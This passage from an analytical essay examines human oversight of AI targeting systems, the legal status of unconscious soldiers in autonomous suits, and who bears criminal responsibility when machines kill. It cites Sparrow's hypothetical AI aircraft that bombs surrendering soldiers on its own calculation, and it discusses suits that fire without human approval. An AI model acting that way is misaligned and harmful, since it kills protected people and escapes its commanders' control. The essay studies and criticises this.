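Suppose 10 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers overrule 2 percent. Even if every refusal is correct, they catch only a fifth of the errors. A higher rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching more errors. A reviewer who rejected one proposal in ten at random would overrule as often as a perfect reviewer but would catch only a tenth of the errors.

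The army therefore has to measure *c* directly, by planting false proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to an innocent bag. An army would have to make sure that a planted target could never be sent to a weapon. It should also count how many sound proposals the reviewers reject, or it may train them to repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew.

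None of these measures will work if refusing harms a reviewer's career. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said of the demand for more targets, "They were always pressuring us". Under such pressure, even an analyst with an hour for each file and a perfect record in tests might approve a target that should be refused.

### The soldier as the last check

A soldier who gets her targets from a headset is the last person who can stop the shot. In one respect she is better placed to do so than an officer at headquarters, because she can see the target herself. For example, a soldier at the gate in Minab would have known that the target was a school.

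In most other respects she is a weak check. She may have two seconds in a doorway, where the cadets had seven or ten, and she sees the machine's mark before she forms her own view. She cannot tell whether the mark comes from a drone that watched the man pick up a rifle or from a bad guess about a shadow. If the headset logs the marks she ignores, she is less free to overrule the machine. She can also make an error of omission if she relaxes because the headset has not marked the man behind the curtain.

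How well a soldier protects civilians from the headset's errors depends heavily on how often she catches them. Suppose the headset wrongly marks two in every 100 civilians as gunmen. If soldiers followed wrong marks as rarely as the cadets followed wrong advice (8.3% of the time), they would shoot about one civilian in 600. If haste and habit made them follow four wrong marks out of five, they would shoot about one in 60. An army could estimate how often its soldiers follow wrong marks by planting some in training exercises, and should do so before describing the soldier as a safeguard.

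The soldier can still act as a check, because her rifle does not fire unless she pulls the trigger. Hesitating protects the family behind the sofa but may endanger her, so she will feel pressure to trust the mark. If a machine moves her finger, the rifle can fire without her choosing to.

An unconscious soldier can't check what a rescue suit is doing, so somebody else would have to, such as a medic with a video feed. The medic would have minutes instead of seconds to decide, relevant training and no reason to hurry the casualty into danger. It would be harder to choose what the suit should do when the medic doesn't answer, because stopping might leave the wearer lying in the open. It would be safer for the suit to continue to the nearest cover the medic had already approved and lay the casualty down there. A medic watching ten suits could look at each for only six seconds in every minute,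 and a casualty could begin to choke during the other 54.

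## The legal status of an unconscious soldier whose equipment keeps acting

A medic watching a video feed may know that the soldier in the suit is unconscious, but an enemy across the field sees only a suit lying, walking or firing, and has to decide whether he may shoot at it. The main rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, whose drafters in the 1970s could assume that a soldier who passed out also stopped fighting.

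### The rule and the states it binds

Article 41 counts an unconscious soldier as hors de combat because he is "incapable of defending himself". He keeps the protection only if "he abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". Read literally, both conditions concern what the soldier himself does, so a soldier who does nothing because he is unconscious meets them.

The 1987 official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives some support to a less literal reading. The relevant passages, reproduced by Case Matrix Network, an online reference on war crimes, base the protection on helplessness rather than injury. A soldier with a shattered leg who is still aiming his rifle is a lawful target, as is a wounded person who is firing, however severe the wounds. Case Matrix Network also quotes the legal scholars Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who define hostile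 acts as those showing that a person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it.

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 separately protects wounded soldiers. Article 41 only forbids the enemy from attacking an unconscious soldier, whereas the Convention also requires the enemy to search for him and treat him. The Convention's protection depends on much the same condition as Article 41's, because the legal definition of the wounded, as the ICRC explains it, excludes people who continue to commit hostile acts despite their injuries.

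Every state has joined the 1949 Conventions, but fewer have joined the Protocol. The ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) listed 169 states as parties by April 2010, and only a few have joined since. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties to it. Article 41 therefore did not bind either side as treaty law when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

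The ICRC lists the ban on attacking people hors de combat as customary law, and *A Cyborg Soldier Is a Soldier Like Any Other* (Delbrassine, 2021) cites the American and Israeli military manuals among its authorities on the protection. The ICRC's version of the rule covers people whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I also covers those he should recognise, so the customary rule may be more lenient towards a careless attacker. Even under the Protocol, as Umbrello and Wood note, such an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the victim's condition. A suit that hides its wearer's condition therefore makes it easier to kill him without committing a war crime.

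### A suit that lies still

If the suit stops when its wearer passes out, he is hors de combat. The enemy could lawfully blow up an empty suit because it is military equipment, but doing so with the man inside would be an attack on him. Soldiers who reach him may take his rifle, switch off the suit and cut him out of the frame, and they must then treat his wounds.

From 200 metres away, a man lying behind a rifle could be unconscious or taking aim. Lying still does not by itself give him legal protection. Umbrello and Wood point out that the enemy may attack a soldier asleep in his barracks, while the 1987 commentary treats an unarmed soldier surprised in his sleep as protected. The difference seems to be that the surprised soldier is already in the enemy's power. An enemy who shot the unconscious man from a distance might have made a reasonable mistake, but a soldier standing beside him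 could hardly claim that.

### A suit that walks towards friendly lines

Attempting to escape normally requires an intention, so an unconscious soldier whose equipment walks him home is arguably not attempting it, even though he appears to be escaping. Case Matrix Network also reads Article 41's condition against attempting to escape as applying only to people who are already in the enemy's power or have offered to surrender, and neither applies to him. However, Article 41 attaches the condition to all three groups it protects, including the unconscious, which weakens this second argument.

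The rule on parachutists supports protecting an unconscious soldier whose equipment keeps moving him. Article 42 protects an airman who bails out of an aircraft in distress until he lands, even if the wind is carrying him towards his own side. The commentary compares such an airman to someone who has lost consciousness. The airman and the soldier are both moving but cannot fight, even though both may fight again later.

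The unconscious soldier can also be compared to a wounded man whose comrades are dragging him to safety. The enemy may shoot at the comrades, who are still combatants, but may not aim at the casualty. If the suit takes the comrades' place, the enemy may attack the suit but not the man inside, which is nearly impossible to do with a rifle. Jamming the suit's radio link might stop it without hurting him, but it could also leave him standing in the open.

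Most enemies would see only an armed soldier retreating, and the law lets them shoot a retreating soldier. The wearer could therefore be hors de combat and still be killed without anyone breaking the law.

Designers could reduce that risk by having the suit drop the rifle and flash a signal that both sides have agreed on. Painting a red cross on the suit would not be lawful, because that emblem is reserved for people and equipment assigned exclusively to medical work, and the soldier was fighting in this suit a few minutes earlier.

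The suit might also walk off with its wearer after the enemy has captured him. He still intends nothing, but his captors have a better reason to stop him. The Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, treats firing at an escaping prisoner as an extreme measure that guards may take only after a warning. Since an unconscious prisoner cannot hear a warning, the guards should hold the suit down or cut its power.

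### A suit that keeps sending data

Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, imagine a wounded soldier whose brain implant keeps sending headquarters his location and perhaps parts of what he sees and hears. The soldier does nothing, but the data may directly support the battle, and such support is part of Bothe, Partsch and Solf's definition of a hostile act. A suit with a camera and a microphone would create the same problem. Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask how his captors should treat him and suggest that the two sides agree on a way to show that such devices are off.

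The unconscious soldier's status depends largely on what his suit sends. A beacon that shows medics where he is helps only him, while live video that guides artillery onto the enemy soldiers around him helps his side fight. Umbrello and Wood argue that a person's status depends on what the two sides can do to each other. On that view, the same video may affect his status when artillery is within range but not when it is out of range, because then the video threatens nobody.

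They argue similarly that an army fighting for a city can treat most enemy soldiers as still fighting, but that once it holds the city, most of the people there are in its power. Soldiers who hold the ground around an unconscious man can pull out his suit's battery, so they don't need to kill him to stop the video, but soldiers still under fire may be unable to reach him.

Even if an unconscious soldier's equipment keeps sending data, the better reading is that he keeps his protection and the enemy may attack only the equipment. He did not choose to send the data after he passed out, and he cannot stop it. Military radios already report their users' positions automatically. If that were enough to end the protection, almost any casualty with a working radio would lose it.

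The radio is usually a lawful target, since military communications equipment is a military objective. Jamming a suit's radio would not injure the wearer. Implants are harder to attack without injuring the user. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code that disables hundreds of implants at once and may damage the users' brains. Some of those users could be medics or wounded soldiers. The law forbids causing unnecessary suffering even to combatants, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker's proportionality calculation must include harm to soldiers who are hors de combat.

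An enemy with a radio receiver could detect that the suit was transmitting, but if the signal was encrypted, he could not tell a rescue beacon from a target video. He might therefore reasonably jam the signal, but he would have much less excuse for shooting a man who was lying still.

### McAllister, Delbrassine and the off switch

In 2019 Amanda McAllister argued in the *Journal of Law & Cyber Warfare* that the existing rules could not deal with a "telepath pilot", a soldier who flies a drone by thought through a brain implant. She points out that scholars disagree on whether such a soldier is a person or a weapon. Only people can be hors de combat, so she wants a new Geneva Convention to settle the matter. Delbrassine summarises this argument and then answers it.

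McAllister also thinks the protection would fail even if everyone agreed that the pilot was a person. Captors can see an ordinary prisoner reach for a gun and react, but they cannot see a prisoner directing a drone by thought. In a passage that Delbrassine quotes, McAllister says such a soldier probably cannot surrender believably unless the implant has a "visible and verifiable" way of switching off.

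Delbrassine replies that most writers already treat the pilot as a soldier and the implant as his equipment. He borrows a distinction from the lawyer Eric David between rules that already fit a new situation and rules that can be adapted to it. The implant needs a wireless link to the drone, so captors could jam the link from a distance or put a signal-blocking helmet on the prisoner. The prisoner would then be as harmless as any other, even if the implant had no off switch.

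This works only if the captors know he has an implant. Delbrassine suggests that armies could mark their telepath pilots, develop detectors or give all their troops jammers. If none of that worked, he accepts that lawyers would have to find a legal basis for requiring armies to identify these soldiers.

Delbrassine has the better argument on whether a new treaty is needed, because nothing in Article 41 excludes a person with an implant. But his reply depends on the captors being able to check, which was McAllister's main practical worry. It also makes a prisoner's safety depend on whether the squad that finds him has a jammer.

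Losing consciousness makes the pilot's case easier to judge because he can no longer deliberately order an attack, although his implant may still send data. The suit's case becomes harder because the suit can keep fighting without any thoughts from its wearer. Jamming would stop it from sending video, but not from firing if its own software chose the targets. If its designers had adopted the "fail-deadly" rule that Scharre describes for vehicles that lose contact, jamming could even let the suit attack targets that no human had approved.

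### A suit that keeps firing

On a literal reading of Article 41, an unconscious soldier remains hors de combat while his suit shoots, because he commits no hostile act. One objection is that the article covers people who cannot defend themselves, and a suit that shoots at everyone who approaches is defending him, so he is not hors de combat. Another is that, according to the commentary, nobody has to spare a wounded person who is firing. This passage is weaker support than it seems, because it describes people who fire weapons themselves.

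The enemy may shoot at the suit under either reading, because it is a weapon in use and soldiers may defend themselves against it. The wearer would probably die in either case, but under the literal reading the harm to him would be incidental to an attack on the suit, while under the other the enemy could target him directly.

Whether the soldier is still hors de combat matters more if the enemy knows he is unconscious and has time to wait. Suppose a squad behind a thick wall can see his head hanging and knows the suit has one magazine left. If he is still hors de combat, they should wait until the suit runs out of ammunition, provided that waiting endangers nobody. If he is not, the law of war would normally let them fire at him at once. Once the magazine is empty, he is as helpless as any other unconscious man, and the squad must stop shooting at him on either view.

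A tank crew would be in less danger from the rifle than a squad on foot. Umbrello and Wood would consider a soldier hors de combat if he cannot harm the tank or anyone near it and commits no hostile acts. Firing at the tank is a hostile act even if the shots bounce off the armour, at least when a person fires them.

Most enemies will see only muzzle flashes and reasonably conclude that a soldier is shooting at them. Shooting back will be lawful even if the soldier has been unconscious for ten minutes.

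The greater danger is to other wounded soldiers, including those with no suits. Suppose a squad has to cross a field where 20 enemy soldiers are lying still, and each has a 1 percent chance of wearing a suit that will open fire. If the chances are independent, then:

chance that at least one fires = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Usually at least 19 of the 20 unconscious soldiers will be harmless, but a squad approaching them has nearly a one in five chance of walking into gunfire. Its members will be tempted to shoot all 20 from a distance.

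That would be unlawful without evidence about the particular men. But Article 41 depends partly on what an attacker should recognise in the circumstances, and the more often motionless soldiers open fire, the more reasonable it becomes to doubt that the next one is helpless. In the Pacific during the Second World War, some Japanese soldiers who seemed to be dead, wounded or surrendering attacked the Americans who approached them, and many American troops became unwilling to take prisoners, though racial hatred also played a part.

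### When it would be perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". Examples include pretending to surrender before opening fire and pretending to be too badly wounded to fight.

A suit that fires without a pause does not invite such trust, so its firing is not perfidious, however much it harms the wounded. Its wearer also cannot intend a betrayal while he is unconscious. But the firing could be perfidious if somebody else planned to exploit his condition. Suppose an officer sets the suits to go limp when their wearers pass out, wait until an enemy medic kneels down, and then fire. This would fit the general definition of perfidy even though the wearer really was unconscious, because the officer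 would be using the protection owed to a wounded man to kill the person who honoured it. Feigning a wound is only one of the article's examples.

A software fault could look the same to the medic. The suit might stop because it had lost its target, then start again when she moved into view. Nobody would have intended to betray her, so it would not be perfidy, but other medics would be just as afraid to approach the next casualty. Using a suit to feign death and then return to its own lines would not be perfidy under Article 37 either, because nobody uses the deception to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

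Hidden devices give conscious soldiers more opportunities for perfidy. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a soldier who lays down his visible weapons while silently using an implant to coordinate a strike. If implants became common, they warn, enemies might stop believing that anyone suspected of having one was out of the fight. They propose that a surrendering soldier declare the implant and show that it can no longer be used as a weapon. His captors might also need to check this themselves, perhaps by confirming that the implant is not transmitting, without reading its data.

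An unconscious soldier cannot declare or demonstrate anything, so the suit would have to shut itself down when he passed out and visibly show that it had. A receiver could confirm that the suit was not transmitting, but it may still be able to shoot. A medic would be safer if she could see that the suit had released the rifle and that the rifle was out of reach.

### Whether the suit or the soldier needs a legal review

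Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't bind the United States, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. The article doesn't define its terms, and Moulin's *No More Humans?* shows how much national definitions differ.

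A suit that fires a rifle is part of a weapon system under any of these definitions, but the status of an unarmed suit is less clear. Germany's definition of "means" includes instruments that are not weapons but affect offensive or defensive capacities. That could cover a suit that sends targeting data, and perhaps one that does nothing but carry casualties, if this helps a unit hold its position. Britain treats "means" and "weapons" as similar terms, and France limits means to weapons, projectiles and substances, so either country might decide that an unarmed suit needs no review.

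Patrick Lin asked in *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (Nextgov, 2013) whether technologies that usually act directly only on their user should need a weapons review. Lubell and Al-Khateeb's answer depends on what the technology does. An implant that monitors a soldier purely for medical care would not need a review, but one that also stimulates his brain to improve his performance might. By the same reasoning, a rescue suit could need a new review after a software update that let it choose targets.

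Some scholars would classify the soldier too. Moulin reports that Liivoja and Chircop hold that a soldier on performance-enhancing drugs is not a weapon as long as he can exercise free will, but that he could become one if the technology turned him into "a mere automaton". Lin, Mehlman and Abney doubt that anyone can find the point at which a person who is part machine becomes a weapon, and suggest it would be simpler to call all humans weapons. Sharma and Jha (2025), in *Super Soldiers*, write that an augmented soldier may be a new means or method of warfare.

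Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, whom Moulin also cites, object that the person does not provide the offensive capability. Their view fits the unconscious soldier best because he contributes nothing to the shooting. The software aims, the motors hold the rifle, and the suit would fire just as well without him. Calling him a weapon would also support McAllister's fear that a soldier who counts as an object loses the protection reserved for people. Reviewing the suit as a weapon would address the danger to others without putting his status in doubt.

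The review should cover what the suit does after its wearer passes out, even if its designers expect that to be rare. It should also examine the army's plans for using the suit, because Article 36 covers methods as well as equipment. A plan to leave unconscious soldiers in the field as bait for enemy medics would fail the review even if the suit itself passed.

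## Who is responsible for what a machine-controlled soldier does

A legal review might keep a dangerous suit out of service, but it offers no way to punish anyone after a suit has killed. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) repeats the roboticist Noel Sharkey's example of a mistake soldiers could easily make. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon, and the soldiers take him for an enemy, although he has only shot a wolf that took one of his goats. Suppose he then notices the soldiers, drops the rifle and raises his hands, and one soldier's weapon kills him.

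Deliberately killing a civilian is a war crime, but if the shooter is a machine-controlled soldier, who committed the crime depends on what caused the shot. The soldier may have obeyed an AI's order to fire, a machine may have moved her arm, or an implant in her brain may have fired the weapon before she consciously decided anything.

### What a conviction requires

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out the usual tests for criminal responsibility in its part on *General Principles of Criminal Law*. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the Court, and most soldiers accused of war crimes face their own country's courts, whose rules differ in detail. The Court can try only human beings, so an AI, a company or a state can't be a defendant.

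Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. The soldier must have meant to fire, and must have either meant to kill the man or known that he would die in the ordinary course of events. The Court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness, in which someone sees a risk of death and takes it anyway. Earlier war crimes tribunals accepted recklessness, according to *Brave New World* (White, 2008).

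Criminal responsibility also requires a voluntary act, although the Statute does not define one. White reports that the drafters dropped their definition because they could not agree on when a failure to act should count. Still, legal systems as different as the American, French and Islamic ones require a voluntary act for murder. According to White, the requirement exists because courts had no way to prove what someone was thinking, and because it is unfair to punish people for bad thoughts they never acted on. A brain implant that records its user's intentions would weaken the first reason but not the second.

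The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a country at war responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, although no court had convicted any of the ship's crew. Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. The goatherd's family would need their government's help to do the same.

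### The soldier obeys an AI's order

In the first version, the soldier's headset marks the man as a gunman and gives her an order to fire. If she can see his raised hands and fires anyway, she has acted voluntarily and meant to kill him. Article 33 excuses a soldier who followed orders only if she had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot a man with his hands up is manifestly unlawful, so Article 33 does not excuse her.

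Even a less obviously unlawful order might not excuse a soldier if it came from an AI. Article 33 refers to orders from a government or "a superior", and an AI is not obviously a superior, since it has no rank and cannot stand trial. The article does not define the word, but Article 28 treats superiors as people who control their subordinates and may go to prison for failing to.

The soldier's lawyer could reply that her officer told her to obey the headset, so its instructions are his orders, just as a general's order is still his if a clerk types it. That argument holds if the officer approved the target. If the software chose the target without any officer's knowledge, the officer had only given a general order to obey. The soldier could then be punished for ignoring the headset but be unable to cite its instruction in her defence if she obeyed. An army could avoid this by stating in advance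 which officer is treated as having given each machine instruction.

Suppose a wall hides the man's hands, and the soldier sees only his head and the headset's mark. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excuses her if it means she lacked the necessary intent or knowledge. She honestly thought he was a gunman, so she would probably go free, and the headset's good record would make her account easier to believe. Her best defence therefore rests on what the AI told her about the man rather than on its order to shoot.

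Her commander's guilt depends partly on hers. Article 28 makes a commander responsible for his troops' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. He might have read that headsets had marked surrendering men the week before, and still left the headsets on. But if the soldier made an honest mistake, she committed no crime for which Article 28 could hold him responsible, even though this is the case where the software did most to cause the death. His own country's military law might still punish him for neglecting his duty.

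The developers are even harder to convict. The Rome Statute punishes people who help with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which does not describe an engineer who trained a model badly. White cites a British court's conviction of the suppliers of Zyklon B because they knew the gas was being used to kill people. An engineer who knew an army was using the headset to massacre civilians might be in a similar position.

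The man's family could sue the company for an ordinary defect, but an American court would probably reject the claim. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from such claims if they follow a government-approved design and warn the government of dangers they know about. A developer who discloses the headset's error rate can therefore pass much of the legal risk to the army.

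The state is responsible if the killing broke the law of war, whether or not the soldier was at fault. It could argue that the killing was a reasonable mistake and so broke no rule. The family would answer that the army had to take feasible precautions, including testing the headset on people with their hands up.

### A machine moves the soldier's arm

In the second version, the soldier is awake and tries to hold fire, but electrodes on her forearm bend her finger. She does not need an excuse, because she never meant to fire. None of the excuses listed in Article 31 quite fits her anyway. She is not mentally ill or drunk, and duress means giving in to a threat, which she does not do.

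Her earlier choices might still make her guilty. The Rome Statute does not excuse someone who chose to get drunk knowing, or ignoring the risk, that he was likely to commit a crime while drunk. A prosecutor could reason similarly about a soldier who put on the electrodes knowing that the system shot people who surrendered. The prosecutor would also have to show that she had a real choice about wearing them.

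The muscle-stimulation experiments suggest that the soldier's own account may not settle whether she or the device fired. If the device only sped up a shot she had already decided to fire, she is as responsible as she would be with an ordinary rifle. To establish whether that happened, a court would need a record of when the current started and whether her muscles were already active.

An officer who deliberately uses the soldier's arm to kill the man is guilty even though she is not. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a crime committed "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The usual example is a poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to give the fatal dose. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends the work of Neha Jain, a legal scholar who has examined whether doctrines like these could cover autonomous weapons.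 Article 25 closely fits the case of a soldier whose arm a machine moves because the officer is using a person, not just a weapon.

This doctrine does not apply if the officer meant to attack only enemy fighters and the software misread the raised hands. Neither he nor the engineers intended to kill a civilian. Since the soldier committed no crime, the officer is not liable under Article 28 either. It may be that no individual is guilty of a war crime and only the state is responsible. The state could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that a machine fired the rifle, because members of its armed forces put the soldier in the device and switched it on.

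### An implant fires before the soldier decides

Koecke compares two ways of using a brain implant to control a machine gun on a robot vehicle. With an active interface, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with her right hand. The computer recognises the brain signal and fires. With a reactive interface, the computer shows her a new picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds and fires when her brain reacts to a target. That reaction comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after she sees the picture, before she is aware of it. She can disconnect the interface at any time, but she cannot stop a particular shot.

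Koecke concludes that the active interface is lawful because its user can hesitate, look again and consider who else might be hurt, as with any remotely controlled gun. She considers the reactive interface unlawful because its user cannot ensure that it attacks only lawful targets.

A defender of the reactive interface could propose testing it in a simulation and having the soldier review each shot afterwards at leisure. If she nearly always agreed with her reactions, she could predict that they would be lawful in combat. Koecke answers that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, including after the tests are over. Koecke also argues that the soldier will judge at least as well when deciding consciously, so letting her do so is an obvious precaution.

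Experiments support her caution. In a 2017 study she cites, participants had to shoot people carrying guns and spare people without them, and median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent. At five pictures a second, a soldier would see 300 a minute, so even a 5 percent error rate would mean 15 errors a minute. Those errors would include failing to shoot armed men as well as shooting unarmed people. The goatherd would be a particularly hard case, because the soldier's brain might react to the rifle at his feet before she noticed his hands.

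Koecke's weakest argument is that banning reactive interfaces would slow both sides equally, and that an army cannot use a faster pace of battle as an excuse if it helped to create that pace. This assumes that the enemy obeys the ban. If the enemy does not, a soldier who stops to decide consciously may be killed before she finishes. Her army would then have a real military reason to want the interface, though this would not help the goatherd.

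Koecke leaves individual guilt to later work, but White had taken it up in 2008. White starts from an experiment that the physiologist Benjamin Libet reported in 1983. People flexed a wrist whenever they wanted and used a moving dot to note when they first intended to do it. The intention came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but brain activity linked to the movement began about 350 milliseconds before the intention. Libet thought people still had about 100 milliseconds to veto the movement, a chance they would lose if a weapon fired on the earlier brain activity.

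White argues that a prosecutor might then be unable to prove either a voluntary act or intent. Scientists still disagree about what Libet's findings mean. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the early activity might be partly random fluctuation instead of a hidden decision. If they are right, a weapon that responded to this activity might sometimes fire when the soldier would never have decided to. White's main point holds either way, because it depends on whether the soldier has time to stop the shot.

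Even with an active interface, a court might struggle to establish what caused a wrongful killing. Gielas notes that the cause could be the user's intention, a faulty device or software that misread the brain signal. She suggests that records of the soldier's stress and mental workload could help to tell these causes apart. But White notes that accused people have a right not to testify against themselves, and a soldier could object that using her brain data as evidence would make her do that.

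If the soldier could not have stopped the shot, White would hold the people who approved the weapon responsible. He wants command responsibility to cover those who authorise such weapons despite an unreasonable risk of war crimes, including civilian developers who know the secret test results. Otherwise, he warns, a state could develop weapons that let its forces kill unlawfully, and no one could be punished. It would also be unfair to blame the operator just for being the last person involved.

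This would require new law, because the Rome Statute forbids judges from extending a crime by analogy. It would also have to define what risk is unreasonable. If a reactive interface shot fewer civilians than conscious soldiers did, prosecuting its designers might lead armies to choose an alternative that is more dangerous to civilians. Governments might not want such a law. White recalls that the United States shielded the Nazi rocket engineer Wernher von Braun from prosecution because it wanted his expertise.

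If Koecke is right, using the reactive interface violates the law of war, and the state is responsible for the goatherd's death regardless of what the soldier's brain was doing.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

So in some cases a machine kills a civilian and no court can convict anybody. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that the problem is moral as well as legal. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden, and asks whom we should blame.

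Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine learned from experience and did something they could not have predicted. Sparrow compares them to parents whose grown-up children have left home. A commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks punishing the commander for its choice is unfair. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does.

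Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and their families, and concludes that using these machines is wrong. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

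He adds that giving a human the final say does not always solve the problem. A fighter pilot may approve an attack because software has marked an approaching aircraft as hostile. The soldier who saw only a head and a red mark is in the same position.

One reply is that whoever deploys the machine is responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to say that a weapon genuinely makes decisions but is not responsible for them. If it does not, people make the decisions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre, also insists that commanders remain responsible. It warns that leaders may use confidence scores and official procedures as "moral insulation", so that a killing feels technically authorised and not like something they did.

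This reply works well for the machines armies have or are likely to have soon, which Sparrow himself compared in 2007 to other long-range weapons. A commander who uses a headset knowing that it misreads one surrender in 50 accepts that risk much as an artillery officer does. He may not be guilty of a war crime, because accepting a risk of death is not the same as intending it, but he can still owe the victim's family an explanation and lose his command. The reply is weaker if he could not have known the risk, for instance because an update changed the software overnight.

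Other philosophers suggest settling responsibility in advance by having a sufficiently senior person, such as a general, agree to answer for whatever the machine does. This would remove some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the general would have volunteered. It would also tell the goatherd's family who was responsible. But his agreement would not establish the intent that Article 30 requires, so a court could not imprison him for murder on that basis. He might also sign without reading the test results, unless he had the power to switch the system off and would lose his career if it failed.

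### Whether people who obey feel that they acted

If people feel less responsible when they follow orders, a soldier might restrain herself less even though the law holds her fully responsible. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied this feeling with volunteers who give each other real electric shocks. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues tested Belgian civilians and military personnel.

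One participant could press a key to give another a painful shock and earn extra money, or press a different key to give no shock. Sometimes the participant chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter gave the order. A tone followed each press, and the participant estimated the delay in milliseconds. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, makes them move. The estimate therefore indirectly measures how much participants felt the action was their own.

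In the first study, 39 civilian students judged the delays to be shorter after free choices than after orders, as in Caspar's earlier work. The estimates of 38 junior officer cadets hardly differed, because the cadets felt less agency than the civilians when they chose freely, not because they felt more under orders. In both groups, the brain's response to the tone was weaker after orders. It made no difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders.

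The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency after free choices than after orders. The privates showed no such difference. Caspar and colleagues suggest that working in a strict hierarchy reduces people's sense of agency, and that officer training may restore it. The study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their careers, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. However, the junior cadets who stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left, which makes it less likely that the senior cadets had simply felt more agency from the start.

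A later brain-scanning study gave a partly different result. Axel Cleeremans and collaborators scanned 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians as they made their own choices or followed orders, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* reports that participants' sense of agency fell under orders, with no significant difference between the groups. Discover's *What Happens in Our Brain When We're Given Questionable Orders?* notes that the cadets were training to take responsibility, so soldiers who mainly carry out orders might respond differently.

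These experiments make it plausible that a soldier would feel less that a shot was her own doing if a headset ordered it, but they do not show this, because a human gave every order. A soldier might feel even less responsible when obeying a machine that seems to know more than she does, or more responsible because no officer has shared the decision with her. A court also cannot tell from an estimate of milliseconds whether she meant to kill. The participants pressed the keys themselves, so the results provide little evidence about a soldier whose finger a machine moves.

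The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* explains that some military ethicists worry AI will weaken soldiers' self-restraint by leaving it unclear who is responsible. In 2024, researchers in Canberra asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that interpreted the images. The centre reports that the software made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted what they could see. A soldier who sees only a head above a wall has much less information and is more likely to rely on the headset.

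## What states have agreed about human control of weapons

When a soldier shoots at a head above a wall because her headset marked it, she pulls the trigger herself, but it is harder to say whether a human controlled the shot. Governments have debated a similar question in Geneva since 2014, but about weapons rather than soldiers.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

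### The draft of December 2025

The experts' working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that needs no human operator to intervene while it identifies, selects and engages a target. A weapon still counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it only injures people or destroys objects.

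Small changes in this wording affect which weapons it covers. The November 2024 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. That would have included a weapon that chose among targets people had already identified. Under the December draft, the weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. It does not fix an amount, because a gun defending a ship on the open sea needs different supervision from a drone over a town. It does list measures that states should take:

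- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without a human.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself.

Under other provisions, states should reduce automation bias as far as possible, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. None of this requires a person to approve each shot. An army could switch on a weapon, let it choose and attack military targets in a marked area for an hour, and still follow the draft.

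### Why the order of the words mattered

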